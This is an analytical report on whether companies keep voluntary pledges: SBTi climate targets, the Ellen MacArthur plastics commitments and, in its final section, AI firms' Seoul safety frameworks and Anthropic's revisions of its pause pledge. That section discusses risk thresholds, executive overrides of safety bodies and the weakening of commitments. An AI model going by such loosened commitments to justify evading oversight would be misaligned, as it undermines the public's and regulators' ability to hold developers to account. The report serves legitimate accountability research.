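Both companies had flat emissions from 2021 to 2025, but Company A has almost finished its planned cuts, while Company B has not started. Other companies in the 58% may have intensity targets or later deadlines. A rise in reported Scope 3 emissions can also mean that a company has begun to count emissions it used to leave out.

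In a Conference Board poll, only 24% of corporate sustainability executives were confident about most of their company's targets. The most common answer was that some targets were on track and others uncertain. When asked what might lead their company to change or delay a target, 55% chose cost, returns or competition for capital. Electricity demand is another problem, especially for companies building AI data centres. Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, and Amazon's Scope 2 emissions rose 34%.

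Some companies will probably revise their targets before 2030. Tonello distinguishes three kinds of change: technical corrections, such as a new baseline after better measurement; resets, which allow more time or a smaller cut; and retreats, in which a company drops a target without a credible replacement. Outsiders can tell these apart only if the company explains what it changed and keeps reporting against the old target.

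### What NewClimate found at 55 large companies

NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (Hans, Smit and colleagues, 2025) examines the plans of 55 large multinationals in more depth. The companies' emissions, including those of suppliers and customers, were equivalent to about 15% of the world total in 2019. It was often unclear what the companies had promised. For 16 of the 55, the researchers could not determine how large a cut the 2030 target required across all three scopes. For about another quarter, they could estimate it only with increasingly uncertain assumptions.

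The reasons differed by industry. Food companies planned to count carbon stored in soil and trees towards their targets without saying how much. Technology companies relied heavily on market-based accounting for electricity. Several carmakers had targets for emissions per vehicle, which are hard to translate into total emissions without knowing how many vehicles they will sell.

The clothing company lululemon used a target based on emissions relative to profit. A company can meet this kind of target even if its total emissions rise. For example, if a company with emissions of 100 promises to cut its emissions per dollar of profit by 40% and its profit doubles, its emissions can rise to 120 and it will still meet the target.

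A year earlier, NewClimate's researchers had estimated that the median company's 2030 targets would cut emissions by 30% to 33% from 2019, compared with the global cut of about 43% needed over the same period to limit warming to 1.5°C. In 2025, too few targets were clear enough to calculate a median. The researchers also could not generally establish how much the companies had cut emissions since 2019, because so many had published incomplete or inconsistent data.

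Hans and colleagues also rated the integrity of the overall climate strategies of 20 of the companies on a five-point scale. None was rated "high" or "reasonable", the top two levels. H&M Group, Stellantis and Apple were among the few rated "moderate". NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026) adds that no company has received a "high" overall rating in any of the Monitor's four editions.

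The Monitor also has weaknesses. Its researchers rely mostly on companies' published statements without verifying them, so a poor rating can mean that a company disclosed too little. They also use demanding benchmarks, which helps explain why they called the 2030 targets of four of the five technology companies "unclear" or "very poor", while the SBTi and the rating agency MSCI considered most of the sector's targets to be in line, or nearly in line, with 1.5°C. None of these assessments shows whether a company will meet its target, because they evaluate only what it has promised.

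Hans and colleagues saw no sign that the 55 companies as a group were removing or weakening their climate targets, and adidas, H&M Group and Inditex had strengthened theirs in the previous two years. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2025) quotes the tracker's lead, John Lang, as saying that only fossil fuel companies and their financiers were backtracking.

The record from 2020 is a reason to treat this cautiously. Companies can keep a target on their website while making little progress towards it, and it is harder to notice when a company stops reporting a target in a questionnaire than when it publicly abandons one. The 55 companies are also famous and closely watched, and Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more media coverage of their emissions were less likely to let their targets disappear.

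### What the SBTi does when companies fall short

The SBTi distinguishes between a commitment, which is a promise to set a target, and a target it has validated. By the SBTi's count, 2,589 companies had commitments but no validated target at the end of 2025.

Hans and colleagues report that in June 2025 the SBTi listed the status "commitment removed" for the meat company JBS, for Amazon, and for the net-zero pledges of Ford and General Motors. Ford and General Motors still had validated near-term targets. The label gives outsiders a public record of the removed commitment, which they never had for the 2020 targets that disappeared. But it applies to promises to set a target and gives no information about emissions.

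For companies that did set a target, SBTi's *Main Changes Document Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) lists the final assessment in the revised standard as entirely new. A company must also report its progress on each target every year and describe any obstacles. Beveridge & Diamond note that it must complete the final assessment within 12 months of the end of the target period, then let the SBTi publish the relevant results on its public dashboard within another six months. If a target period closes at the end of 2032, outsiders may have to wait until mid-2034 to see the result there.

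These rules should make it much harder for a target to disappear, at least while a company stays in the scheme. They do less to penalise companies that miss their targets. Under the SBTi's best-efforts rule, a company that falls short can set new targets if it has used the means available to it and taken credible action against the obstacles. The standard leaves it to a separate assurance manual to define the minimum progress a company must make, so the system's strictness will depend largely on that manual.

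A company that misses its target must make steeper cuts in the next period, but it doesn't have to make up for the extra emissions. In a simplified example, a company emits 100 units a year in 2030 and plans to cut annual emissions by 5 units each year, reaching 75 in 2035 and zero in 2050. If it is still emitting 100 units a year in 2035, it must then cut about 6.7 units each year to reach zero on time. Even if it does, it will emit about 1,250 units between 2030 and 2050 instead of 1,000, or 25% more. The SBTi recommends that companies that miss their targets pay for carbon removals, but does not require it.

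The SBTi justifies this leniency by saying that companies depend on suppliers, power grids and technologies they don't control. Expelling every company that misses its target could also encourage others to choose easy targets or leave before the deadline, and outsiders would then be less able to track their progress. This concern is reasonable, but overly ambitious targets do not seem to have been the main problem in 2020, since Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company failed to meet it.

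NewClimate Institute welcomed the SBTi's move from checking targets to checking progress, but warned that the new standard's flexible rules may not separate serious companies from those doing the minimum. Under the previous rules, the fast-fashion company Shein received the same 1.5°C validation as H&M Group, although NewClimate considered H&M's strategy much more credible. The new standard also makes net-zero targets optional and puts more weight on five-year targets. That could improve accountability, since a company's current managers are more likely to be in charge in five years than in 2050.

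The change comes late for targets due in 2030. Companies can still submit targets under the old rules until the end of 2027. The SBTi says its new progress assessment will be "available" to companies with such targets, which suggests that it is optional.

### The SBTi's evidence that its targets work

In November 2025 the SBTi published its own report on the effects of its targets. According to ESG Dive, the report drew on a survey of 171 companies that had held a validated target for more than two years, a review of 22 studies, and three case studies. In the survey, 95% of companies reported a positive effect on their reputation, 90% on their climate ambition and 86% on how fast they were cutting emissions.

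The survey shows that many participants value the scheme, but it is weak evidence about emissions. The companies judged their own progress, and those that had lost interest in their targets were probably less likely to reply. The 171 respondents were a small fraction of those eligible, since about 4,200 companies had validated targets at the end of 2023. The benefit they reported most often was a better reputation, which Jiang and colleagues found companies gained as soon as they announced a target.

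The review of studies is more relevant. The SBTi concluded that its targets are associated with meaningful cuts in companies' emissions, especially when outsiders have validated the targets and checked the data. It also concluded that cutting Scope 3 emissions remains the biggest difficulty. But companies that were already cutting emissions may have been more likely to set targets. The SBTi could strengthen its case by publishing the outcome of every validated target whose deadline has passed, including those of companies that have since left the scheme.

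## What happened to the 2025 plastic packaging targets

Outsiders could see which companies were falling behind on plastics without searching old questionnaires, because the Ellen MacArthur Foundation has published a progress report on the Global Commitment every year since 2019, with results for individual companies. In 2022, three years before the deadline, Recycling Today reported the foundation's warning that most organisations would "almost certainly" miss the main recyclability target.

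By 2024, the brands and retailers in the scheme had cut their use of virgin plastic by 6% since 2018 and more than tripled their share of recycled plastic, but they were still well short of most of their 2025 goals.

### Who signed and what they promised

The Ellen MacArthur Foundation and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Global Commitment in October 2018. According to the foundation's *New Plastics Economy Global Commitment June 2019 Report* (2019), nearly 200 businesses had signed within seven months, and they accounted for more than 20% of the world's plastic packaging. Six of the ten largest makers of everyday consumer goods had joined: Nestlé, PepsiCo, Unilever, Coca-Cola, L'Oréal and Mars. Procter & Gamble, AB InBev, JBS and Tyson Foods had not. Only five of the 15 largest retailers and two major producers of raw plastic had signed.

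Signatories shared one numerical target and set the others themselves. In the table, "recycled content" means plastic from packaging that consumers have used and thrown away.

| Subject | Promise for 2025 | Who set the level |
|---|---|---|
| Recyclability | Make all plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable | Common target of 100% for all 123 brands, retailers and packaging producers |
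| Recycled content | Use a larger share of recycled plastic | Each company, with an average of 25% among brands and retailers |
| Virgin plastic | Use less of it | Each company |
| Problematic packaging | Eliminate unnecessary or harmful items | Each company chose items and dates, such as an end to PVC or plastic straws |
| Reuse | Move from single-use towards refillable or returnable packaging | No common number |

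The promises were weakest on elimination and reuse, which would have changed companies' business most. The foundation acknowledged in 2019 that signatories would have to aim much higher on both to substantially reduce plastic waste. Diana and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in the plastics pledges of the world's largest companies, which focused more on recycling and packaging than on other ways to address plastic pollution.

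Signatories report each year using common definitions, and the foundation compiles the results. For the *New Plastics Economy Global Commitment 2019 Progress Report* (2019), 176 businesses submitted data, 93% of those eligible. The foundation warned in its June 2019 report that it had neither audited nor checked what signatories submitted. Companies should know how much packaging they buy because they pay for it, so these figures are probably more reliable than estimates of Scope 3 emissions. But outsiders cannot see the invoices, and Surfers Against Sewage doubts the accuracy of the self-reported data because companies have exaggerated their environmental progress before.

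### What counts as recyclable

What the recyclability target requires depends heavily on the definition of "recyclable". In the loosest sense, packaging is recyclable if a suitable plant could process it. The Global Commitment originally set a stricter test, which required collection, sorting and recycling to work in practice and at scale. To pass, a type of packaging usually needed a recycling rate of at least 30% across several regions with a combined population of at least 400 million.

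Suppose a food company uses 1,000 tonnes of plastic packaging a year.

| Packaging | Tonnes | Could a suitable plant recycle it? | Share recycled in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks bottles | 300 | Yes | 40% |
| Tubs | 200 | Yes | 20% |
| Pouches made of one plastic | 400 | Yes | 3% |
| Sachets made of several bonded layers | 100 | No | 0% |

The company can say 90% of its packaging is technically recyclable. With a 30% threshold for recycling in practice, only the bottles count, and its score drops to 30%. If the scheme lowered the threshold to 15%, the tubs would count too and the score would rise to 50%, even though the company had changed nothing. Only 172 tonnes of the packaging, or about 17%, get recycled.

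The strict test also makes a company's score depend on what others do. If local authorities start collecting tubs and the recycling rate passes 30%, every company that sells tubs will score better. But a company that redesigns its pouches so that recycling plants can handle them won't score better until somebody collects the pouches.

Flexible packaging, such as wrappers and pouches, does badly on this test. The Food Packaging Forum reported that Mondelez and Mars scored 20% or less in the 2022 progress report, and suggested that their single-use flexible packaging might be the reason. A large difference between two companies' scores may therefore be mainly due to what they sell, such as drinks or chocolate bars.

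### Results up to 2024

| Measure | Earlier figure | 2024 | Goal for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin plastic, brands and retailers | 4% below 2018 (in 2023) | 6% below 2018 | Almost 20% below 2018, from companies' combined targets in 2021 |
| Recycled content, brands and retailers | 4.6% (2018) | 15.9% | 25% on average |
| Technically recyclable packaging | 83% (2023) | 85% | 100% reusable, recyclable or compostable, on the stricter test |
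| Reusable packaging | No large change | 1.2% | No common number |

Companies have made the most progress on recycled content, which rose from 4.6% to 15.9% (Packaging Dive, 2025), an average of 1.9 percentage points a year. To reach 25% on time, they would have needed another 9.1 points in 2025 alone. At their average pace, they would reach it around 2029.

Virgin plastic use fell less steadily. In 2021, UNEP reported that use among brands and retailers appeared to have peaked and would fall faster by 2025. The next year's progress report showed it back at its 2018 level. Most of the 6% cut therefore came late, and the total cut was less than a third of what companies had planned.

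Reuse has barely developed. The first progress report counted 43 businesses with active reuse pilots, according to UNEP's *The New Plastics Economy* (2019). Five years later, reusable packaging still made up about 1.25% of the total. Companies could keep their promise to work on reuse by running a small trial, and the promise set no target volume for judging the results.

Rachal writes that the foundation's latest analysis, from December 2026, suggests recycled content is still rising and reliance on virgin plastic is still falling. Some companies have published their 2025 results. Henkel, a German maker of detergents and adhesives that signed in 2018, had 28% recycled plastic in its packaging and had designed 88% of its packaging for recycling, according to Packaging Insights' *Henkel partners with WWF to strengthen packaging EPR in Mexico and Türkiye*. It now aims for 100% recyclable packaging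 by 2030, five years after the original deadline.

### Large cuts that missed and small cuts that passed

Individual companies' results show why counting how many targets companies met can be misleading. The 2024 figures in the table come from Recycling Today and are measured from each company's own starting year.

| Company | Change in virgin plastic use | Position against its 2025 target |
|---|---|---|
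| SC Johnson | -33% | Met early |
| FrieslandCampina | -28% | Met early |
| Unilever | -23% | Far from its target of -50% |
| Nestlé | -21% | Short of its target of -33% |
| L'Oréal | -21% | Short of its target of -33% |
| Essity | -20% | Met early |
| Diageo | -16% | Met early |
| Mondelez | -5% | Met early |
| Mars | +1% | Missing |
| Coca-Cola | +10% | Missing |

Mondelez met its target with a cut of 5%, while Unilever was on course to miss its target with a cut more than four times as large. A scorecard that gave one point for each target met would favour Mondelez and encourage other companies to set lower targets. Ranking companies by the size of their cuts would avoid this problem but penalise those that had reduced their packaging before the starting year.

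A company can increase its share of recycled plastic and still use more virgin plastic if its total packaging grows enough. *How much recycled plastic are big brands using?* (Paben, 2019) reported that Coca-Cola already used considerably more recycled plastic than many of its peers in 2018. By 2024 Coca-Cola had increased its recycled share further, but its virgin plastic use had also risen. If a company goes from 100 tonnes of packaging with 10% recycled content to 130 tonnes with 20%, its virgin plastic increases from 90 tonnes to 104.

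### How Unilever's target changed

Unilever announced in October 2019 that it would halve its use of virgin plastic by 2025. At a steady pace, the cut would have reached 25% by 2022, but the company reported 13%. It reported 18% in 2023 and 23% in 2024.

In April 2024, with 20 months left, Unilever replaced the target with a cut of 30% by 2026 and 40% by 2028. It also postponed its goal of making all its plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable. The new deadlines were 2030 for rigid packaging and 2035 for flexible.

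| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | | | | 50% | | |
| Revised target | | | | | 30% | 40% |
| Reported cut | 13% | 18% | 23% | | | |
| Cut if the pace of 5 points a year continues | | | | 28% | 33% | 43% |

The new targets require slightly slower progress than Unilever has been making. Unilever could meet both and probably earn credit, even though it would still not have reached its 2025 goal three years after the deadline. A scorecard that listed only current targets would show the company as on track.

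The revision still had some value, because a target that nobody at the company believes in anymore is unlikely to guide its decisions. Unilever also kept cutting by about 5 points a year, much faster than the average signatory, and gave new dates and numbers that outsiders can check.

### Other companies that cut targets or left

Coca-Cola and PepsiCo weakened goals that were not yet due.

| Company and date | Earlier goal | What replaced it |
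|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola, December 2024 | 50% recycled material in its packaging by 2030 | 35% to 40% by 2035 |
| | A quarter of its drinks in refillable or returnable packaging by 2030 | No numerical goal |
| PepsiCo, May 2025 | 50% recycled content in its plastic packaging by 2030 | At least 40% by 2035 in its main packaging markets |
| | A fifth of its drinks servings through reusable packaging by 2030 | No numerical goal |

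The two companies lowered their recycled-material goals and postponed the deadlines, but progress can still be measured against the new goals. They did not replace their reuse goals, so neither has a future reuse deadline to miss. Signatories as a whole have also made the least progress on reuse.

The foundation also coordinates a network of Plastics Pacts, in which companies, governments and charities pursue shared targets for one country or region. Holly (2025), in a presentation for the foundation, counted 13 pacts with more than 800 member organisations. The US Plastics Pact began in 2020 with targets for 2025, and in 2024 it published a new plan that ran to 2030. By early 2025, Walmart, Nestlé, Mars, Mondelez and L'Oréal had left the pact.

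Nestlé, Mars, Mondelez and L'Oréal left the American pact but still appear in the foundation's Global Commitment figures for 2024. They may have decided that reporting to two schemes on the same packaging was a waste of effort. But a national pact can put more pressure on its members than a global average can, because it deals with one country's recycling system and shoppers. A company with strong results in Europe and weak ones in the United States would have a reason to prefer global reporting.

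### Did signatories do better than the rest of the market?

The foundation defends the Global Commitment mainly by comparing signatories with the wider market. Between 2018 and 2024, signatory brands and retailers cut their virgin plastic use by 6%, while virgin plastic use in the global packaging market rose by 13%. The market's recycled content rose only from 3.4% to 4.2% over the same period.

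This 19-point gap in virgin plastic is up from 12 points a year earlier, when Holly compared a 4% cut by signatories with 8% growth in the market. Most of the increase came from the market figure. If both years' market figures are right, the market's virgin plastic use grew by about 1.6% a year for five years and then by 4.6% in 2024. Demand may have jumped, or the foundation may have changed how it estimates the market.

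The published percentages also allow an estimate of how much of the gap came from recycling and how much from using less packaging. The estimate treats all plastic that isn't recycled as virgin and sets each group's 2018 virgin plastic use at 100.

| | Signatories, 2018 | Signatories, 2024 | Market, 2018 | Market, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin plastic | 100 | 94 | 100 | 113 |
| Recycled content | 4.6% | 15.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
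| Total plastic | 104.8 | 111.8 | 103.5 | 118.0 |
| Change in total plastic | | +7% | | +14% |

By this estimate, signatories used about 7% more plastic packaging in 2024 than in 2018. This fits a complaint that Trellis' *Most companies are fumbling their 2025 plastic waste targets* quoted in 2023 from Louise Edge of Greenpeace UK, that signatories' total plastic use kept rising. About 12 of the 19 points came from the switch to recycled plastic, and the other 7 from slower growth in packaging. Lighter bottles and less wrapping could explain the slower growth, but so could weaker sales.

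The larger part, recycled plastic, raises another difficulty because supplies suitable for packaging are scarce. A signatory that buys more may leave less for other companies, which then buy virgin plastic instead. The foundation's own numbers give some reason to worry about this. Suppose the market average includes signatories, and signatory brands and retailers use 10% of all plastic packaging. For the average to have risen only to 4.2%, recycled content in the rest of the market must have fallen from about 3.3% to 2.9%. It would also have fallen if the signatories' share were anything above roughly 7%.

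The market figures are estimates and may cover different kinds of packaging, so this doesn't prove that signatories took recycled plastic from others. Higher demand should also encourage investment in new recycling plants, which would increase supply over time. But if some of the recycled plastic signatories bought would otherwise have gone to other buyers, the world's use of virgin plastic fell by less than signatories' use did.

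#### Whether signatories were different from the start

Companies chose whether to join, and those that did already had somewhat more recycled content in 2018 (4.6% against 3.4%). That difference is small compared with the 2024 gap, so it can't explain much of it by itself. Differences in products may matter more. Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Nestlé sell large numbers of clear drinks bottles, the easiest kind of food packaging to make from recycled plastic. JBS and Tyson, which had not signed by 2019, mainly sell meat, which usually comes in trays and film. Even if all five had worked equally hard, the drinks companies would probably have increased their recycled content more.

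Location also affects the comparison, because a company that sells mostly in Europe will have slower growth in sales, and therefore in packaging, than one that sells mostly in India, whether or not it signed the commitment. European governments have also pushed companies harder to use recycled plastic. A fair comparison would need non-signatories that sell similar products in the same countries, but few of them publish the necessary data, which the foundation itself has criticized.

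The foundation also highlights its best performers. Holly reported that the top quarter of signatories had cut virgin plastic by 27% by 2023, beating the market by 35 percentage points. This shows that large cuts are possible, but not that the scheme caused them, because the best quarter of almost any group, including non-signatories, will beat the average.

#### Companies that leave

Departures could also make the comparison look too favorable. Imagine ten signatories that each used 100 tonnes of virgin plastic in 2018. Eight cut their use to 95 tonnes, while the other two increase theirs to 120 tonnes and leave the scheme. The ten companies together still use 1,000 tonnes, but the eight that remain can report a 5% cut.

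The number of business signatories does not show how often this happens. It grew from nearly 200 in 2019 to more than 250 in 2025, yet the signatories' share of the world's packaging stayed at about 20%. The new signatories may have been small, or their packaging may have replaced that of companies that left. The foundation could settle this by publishing the 2018 and 2024 totals for every original signatory, using the last reported figure for any that have left.

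Signatories probably improved more than similar companies outside the scheme, because the gap in recycled content appears across many companies and is too large for the initial difference to explain. But the effect is likely well below 19 points, and nobody has separated the pledge's influence from that of products, countries and new laws.

### Who was to blame for the missed targets

The foundation accepts that signatories fell short but says that even the most ambitious companies can't overcome three barriers alone: making reuse work on a large scale, dealing with flexible packaging, and building collection and recycling systems. It also blames companies that never joined. In a passage that Packaging Dive quotes, the foundation argues that companies that shared their progress "faced the closest scrutiny" while the other 80% of the market stayed largely out of sight.

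The complaint about scrutiny is fair. A journalist can use a public report to show that Unilever missed its target, but can't write the same story about a company that set no target and published no data. If only companies that report face criticism, some will conclude that not reporting is safer.

The argument about infrastructure is stronger for the 100% target than for targets to cut virgin plastic. A company cannot make its pouches recyclable in practice if nobody collects them, so the 100% target was partly outside its control. It has much more control over how much virgin plastic it buys, because it can make bottles thinner, remove unnecessary wrapping or sell concentrated products in smaller packs without needing a new recycling plant.

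The barriers were expected. The foundation's 2019 report, which set out the 100% target, also said that governments were essential for setting up and funding collection systems. Companies therefore promised a result for 2025 knowing that it depended on public investment nobody had secured. They could have promised something within their own control, such as redesigning every pack, and listed separately what they needed from governments.

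Early successes weaken the excuse further but do not refute it. SC Johnson and Diageo beat their 2025 goals for recycled content by the end of 2024, reaching 25% and 43% respectively, so companies could find recycled plastic if they were willing to pay enough for it. But both sell many of their products in rigid bottles, and neither needs wrappers for products like chocolate bars.

### The 2030 agenda

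In November 2025 the foundation published its 2030 Plastics Agenda for Business. Packaging World's *With EMF's New 2030 Plastics Agenda Targets, Signatories Pivot* describes its three parts: action by individual companies, joint projects between companies (including competitors), and joint lobbying for better laws. The next phase of the Global Commitment covers action by individual companies. Businesses with 20% of the packaging market had signed up at the launch, and others had 12 months to join.

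For brands and retailers, the main measure is now the reduction in virgin plastic. The foundation reasons that this one number captures the combined effect of less packaging, more reuse and more recycled content. It is an improvement because, under the old measures, Coca-Cola's rising share of recycled plastic could distract from its growing use of virgin plastic. It is also much harder to change the reported tonnage of virgin plastic by redefining a word.

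However, companies choose the size of their own cuts. In 2019 the foundation planned to review its minimum level of ambition every 18 to 24 months and raise it over time. Signatories may now set goals for virgin plastic, recycled content, reuse or design for recycling. The design goal replaces a test that companies found almost impossible to pass with one they can largely pass by themselves. It measures a company's effort more fairly, but the food company in the earlier example would score 90% on it while recyclers processed 17% of its packaging.

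SC Johnson has set some ambitious new targets but weakened another. The company aims to cut virgin plastic by 55% from its 2018 level by 2030, far more than it has achieved so far, and to reach 55% recycled content. But it plans to design only 90% of its packaging for recycling, whereas every brand in the scheme had promised to make 100% of its packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable by 2025.

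The foundation has also simplified its reporting requirements and brought them closer to legal ones, which it hopes will persuade more companies to take part. Its lobbying may matter more, because a law would also cover the 80% of the market that reports nothing. SC Johnson's chief executive, Fisk Johnson, argues that voluntary action "can only go so far" and wants US law to make companies help fund the recycling of their packaging. Governments are also negotiating a global treaty on plastic pollution, and Packaging Insights' *COP31* reports that the next round of talks will take place in March 2027.

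## Tracking AI safety promises that companies can rewrite

When Unilever lowered its plastics target, anyone could compare the old percentage with the new one. AI companies' safety promises are harder to track because most contain no number. A company may promise to hold back a model that becomes too dangerous, but it also defines "too dangerous", tests the model and can change the definition.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

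The best-known promises of this kind are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. The text, which AGORA has archived, groups eight paragraphs under three outcomes: companies manage the severe risks of their models, take responsibility for doing so, and tell the public and governments how they do it. Companies were meant to demonstrate these outcomes through safety frameworks due before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

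Each framework must set thresholds, the levels at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use biological weapons. Companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep a risk below its threshold.

| Outcome | What an outsider can check | What is hard to see |
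|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | Whether the framework contains thresholds and describes safeguards | Whether the company tested thoroughly, and whether it would hold back a finished model |
| Accountability | Whether the framework names the people responsible | Whether those people can stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes |
| Transparency | Whether the company publishes test results and explains the role of outside experts | What it left out |

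The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a launch independently of top executives. It also found that OpenAI's leaders could override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

Stelling and colleagues also concluded that the frameworks' vague wording makes it hard to predict what companies will do or to tell whether they have kept their commitments.

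The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A new version of a framework is therefore not a breach in itself, and anyone tracking the commitments has to judge what changed.

### Two trackers and their counts

The non-profit METR keeps a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that records whether a company has published a framework and links to it. METR says that listing a framework is not an endorsement. The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker goes further by grading each signatory on five components of the commitments.

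The two trackers gave quite different impressions of the 16 original signatories soon after the deadline.

| Tracker | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Has the company published a safety framework? | 10 yes, 2 in part, 4 no |
| The Midas Project | Has it publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments? | 6 yes, 10 no |

The Midas Project (2025) gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Of the ten companies that fell short, at least four, including Meta and xAI, had published a full framework but still failed on some component.

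The Midas Project's grades contain more information than METR's list, but they depend more on the grader's opinion. METR's question is easy to answer consistently, but a company can satisfy it with a weak document.

Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul. MLex (2025) reported that the UK government updated the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The four additions brought the number of signatories to 20, and METR listed frameworks from 11 of them. By December 2025, METR had added Nvidia's framework, bringing its count to 12.

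These are the signatories that were late, published something else or published nothing:

| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| xAI | Published a draft for the deadline, then missed its own date for a final version |
| Nvidia | Joined days before the deadline and published a framework after it |
| IBM | Summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks |
| Samsung | Published a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
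| Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) | No framework on METR's list by December 2025 |
| Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and MiniMax | No framework on METR's list by December 2025 |

xAI's deadline was 10 May 2025, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. It has since published a full framework, and the version that xAI (2026) revised most recently took effect on 30 June 2026. In the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks, about 16 months after the deadline.

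Some of these gaps matter more than others, which a count that weights every signatory equally doesn't show. A company that doesn't build models near the frontier may have little to put in a framework about severe risks, whereas xAI and Mistral both develop large general-purpose models.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

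The company has revised the policy eight times since. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), though the judgements in the last column are not Anthropic's.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model is safely below the thresholds | Looser |
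| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the one for AI research in two, but dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral pause pledge and introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
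| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold, required disclosure of redactions and let fewer staff see unredacted reports | Mixed |

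Counting the versions of Anthropic's policy would be a poor way to measure how far the company has backed away from its commitments. Several versions made Anthropic easier to hold to account, while one removed the promise that had made the policy famous.

#### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations include making strong arguments that a model will not enable catastrophe, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay its own work only in certain competitive situations.

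| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safety |
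| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row follows from the conditions in the other two. It describes a close race in which some developers are careless. In that situation, a pause would set Anthropic back the most and the old pledge would have mattered most.

Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. METR examined the second condition. If models normally became nine times more powerful in a year, measured by computing and efficiency, a year at double speed would make them about 81 times more powerful (9 × 9).

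Version 3.4 clarified that the definition compares overall progress with its earlier pace, not with the pace without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools would have doubled Anthropic's speed compared with having no AI, yet the threshold would not be crossed because overall progress was no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the threshold should catch runaway acceleration, which is a sensible aim. But whether the same tools, with the same effect on research, cross the threshold could depend on how it is worded.

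#### Why Anthropic dropped it, and what critics said

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. It says that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused may lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

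This argument depends on how rivals and legislators would respond to a pause. The world might gain little from Anthropic's absence if rivals carried on at full speed, but it might gain a lot if a pause by a leading company alarmed legislators or made rivals slow down. Nobody has observed either outcome, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

The competition was also foreseeable in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replying to him recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding.

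Karnofsky's defence addresses whether Anthropic broke the letter of its policy, while the critic's argument addresses whether people could rely on it. Job candidates, customers and legislators who heard the stronger version of the commitment could not have known that staff were overstating it. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments.

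The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. They allow a company to change its approach and require it to publish its reasons, which Anthropic did, but they contain no exception for what competitors do. A company that reserves the right to continue when rivals are careless has changed more than its method of keeping risks below the thresholds.

### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

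On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its new policy. It based this on what it expected from future models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

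Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and meeting it would have required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards in place before training or deploying further. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold adds duties on security, monitoring and outside review, but the policy requires a delay only in the competitive situations described above.

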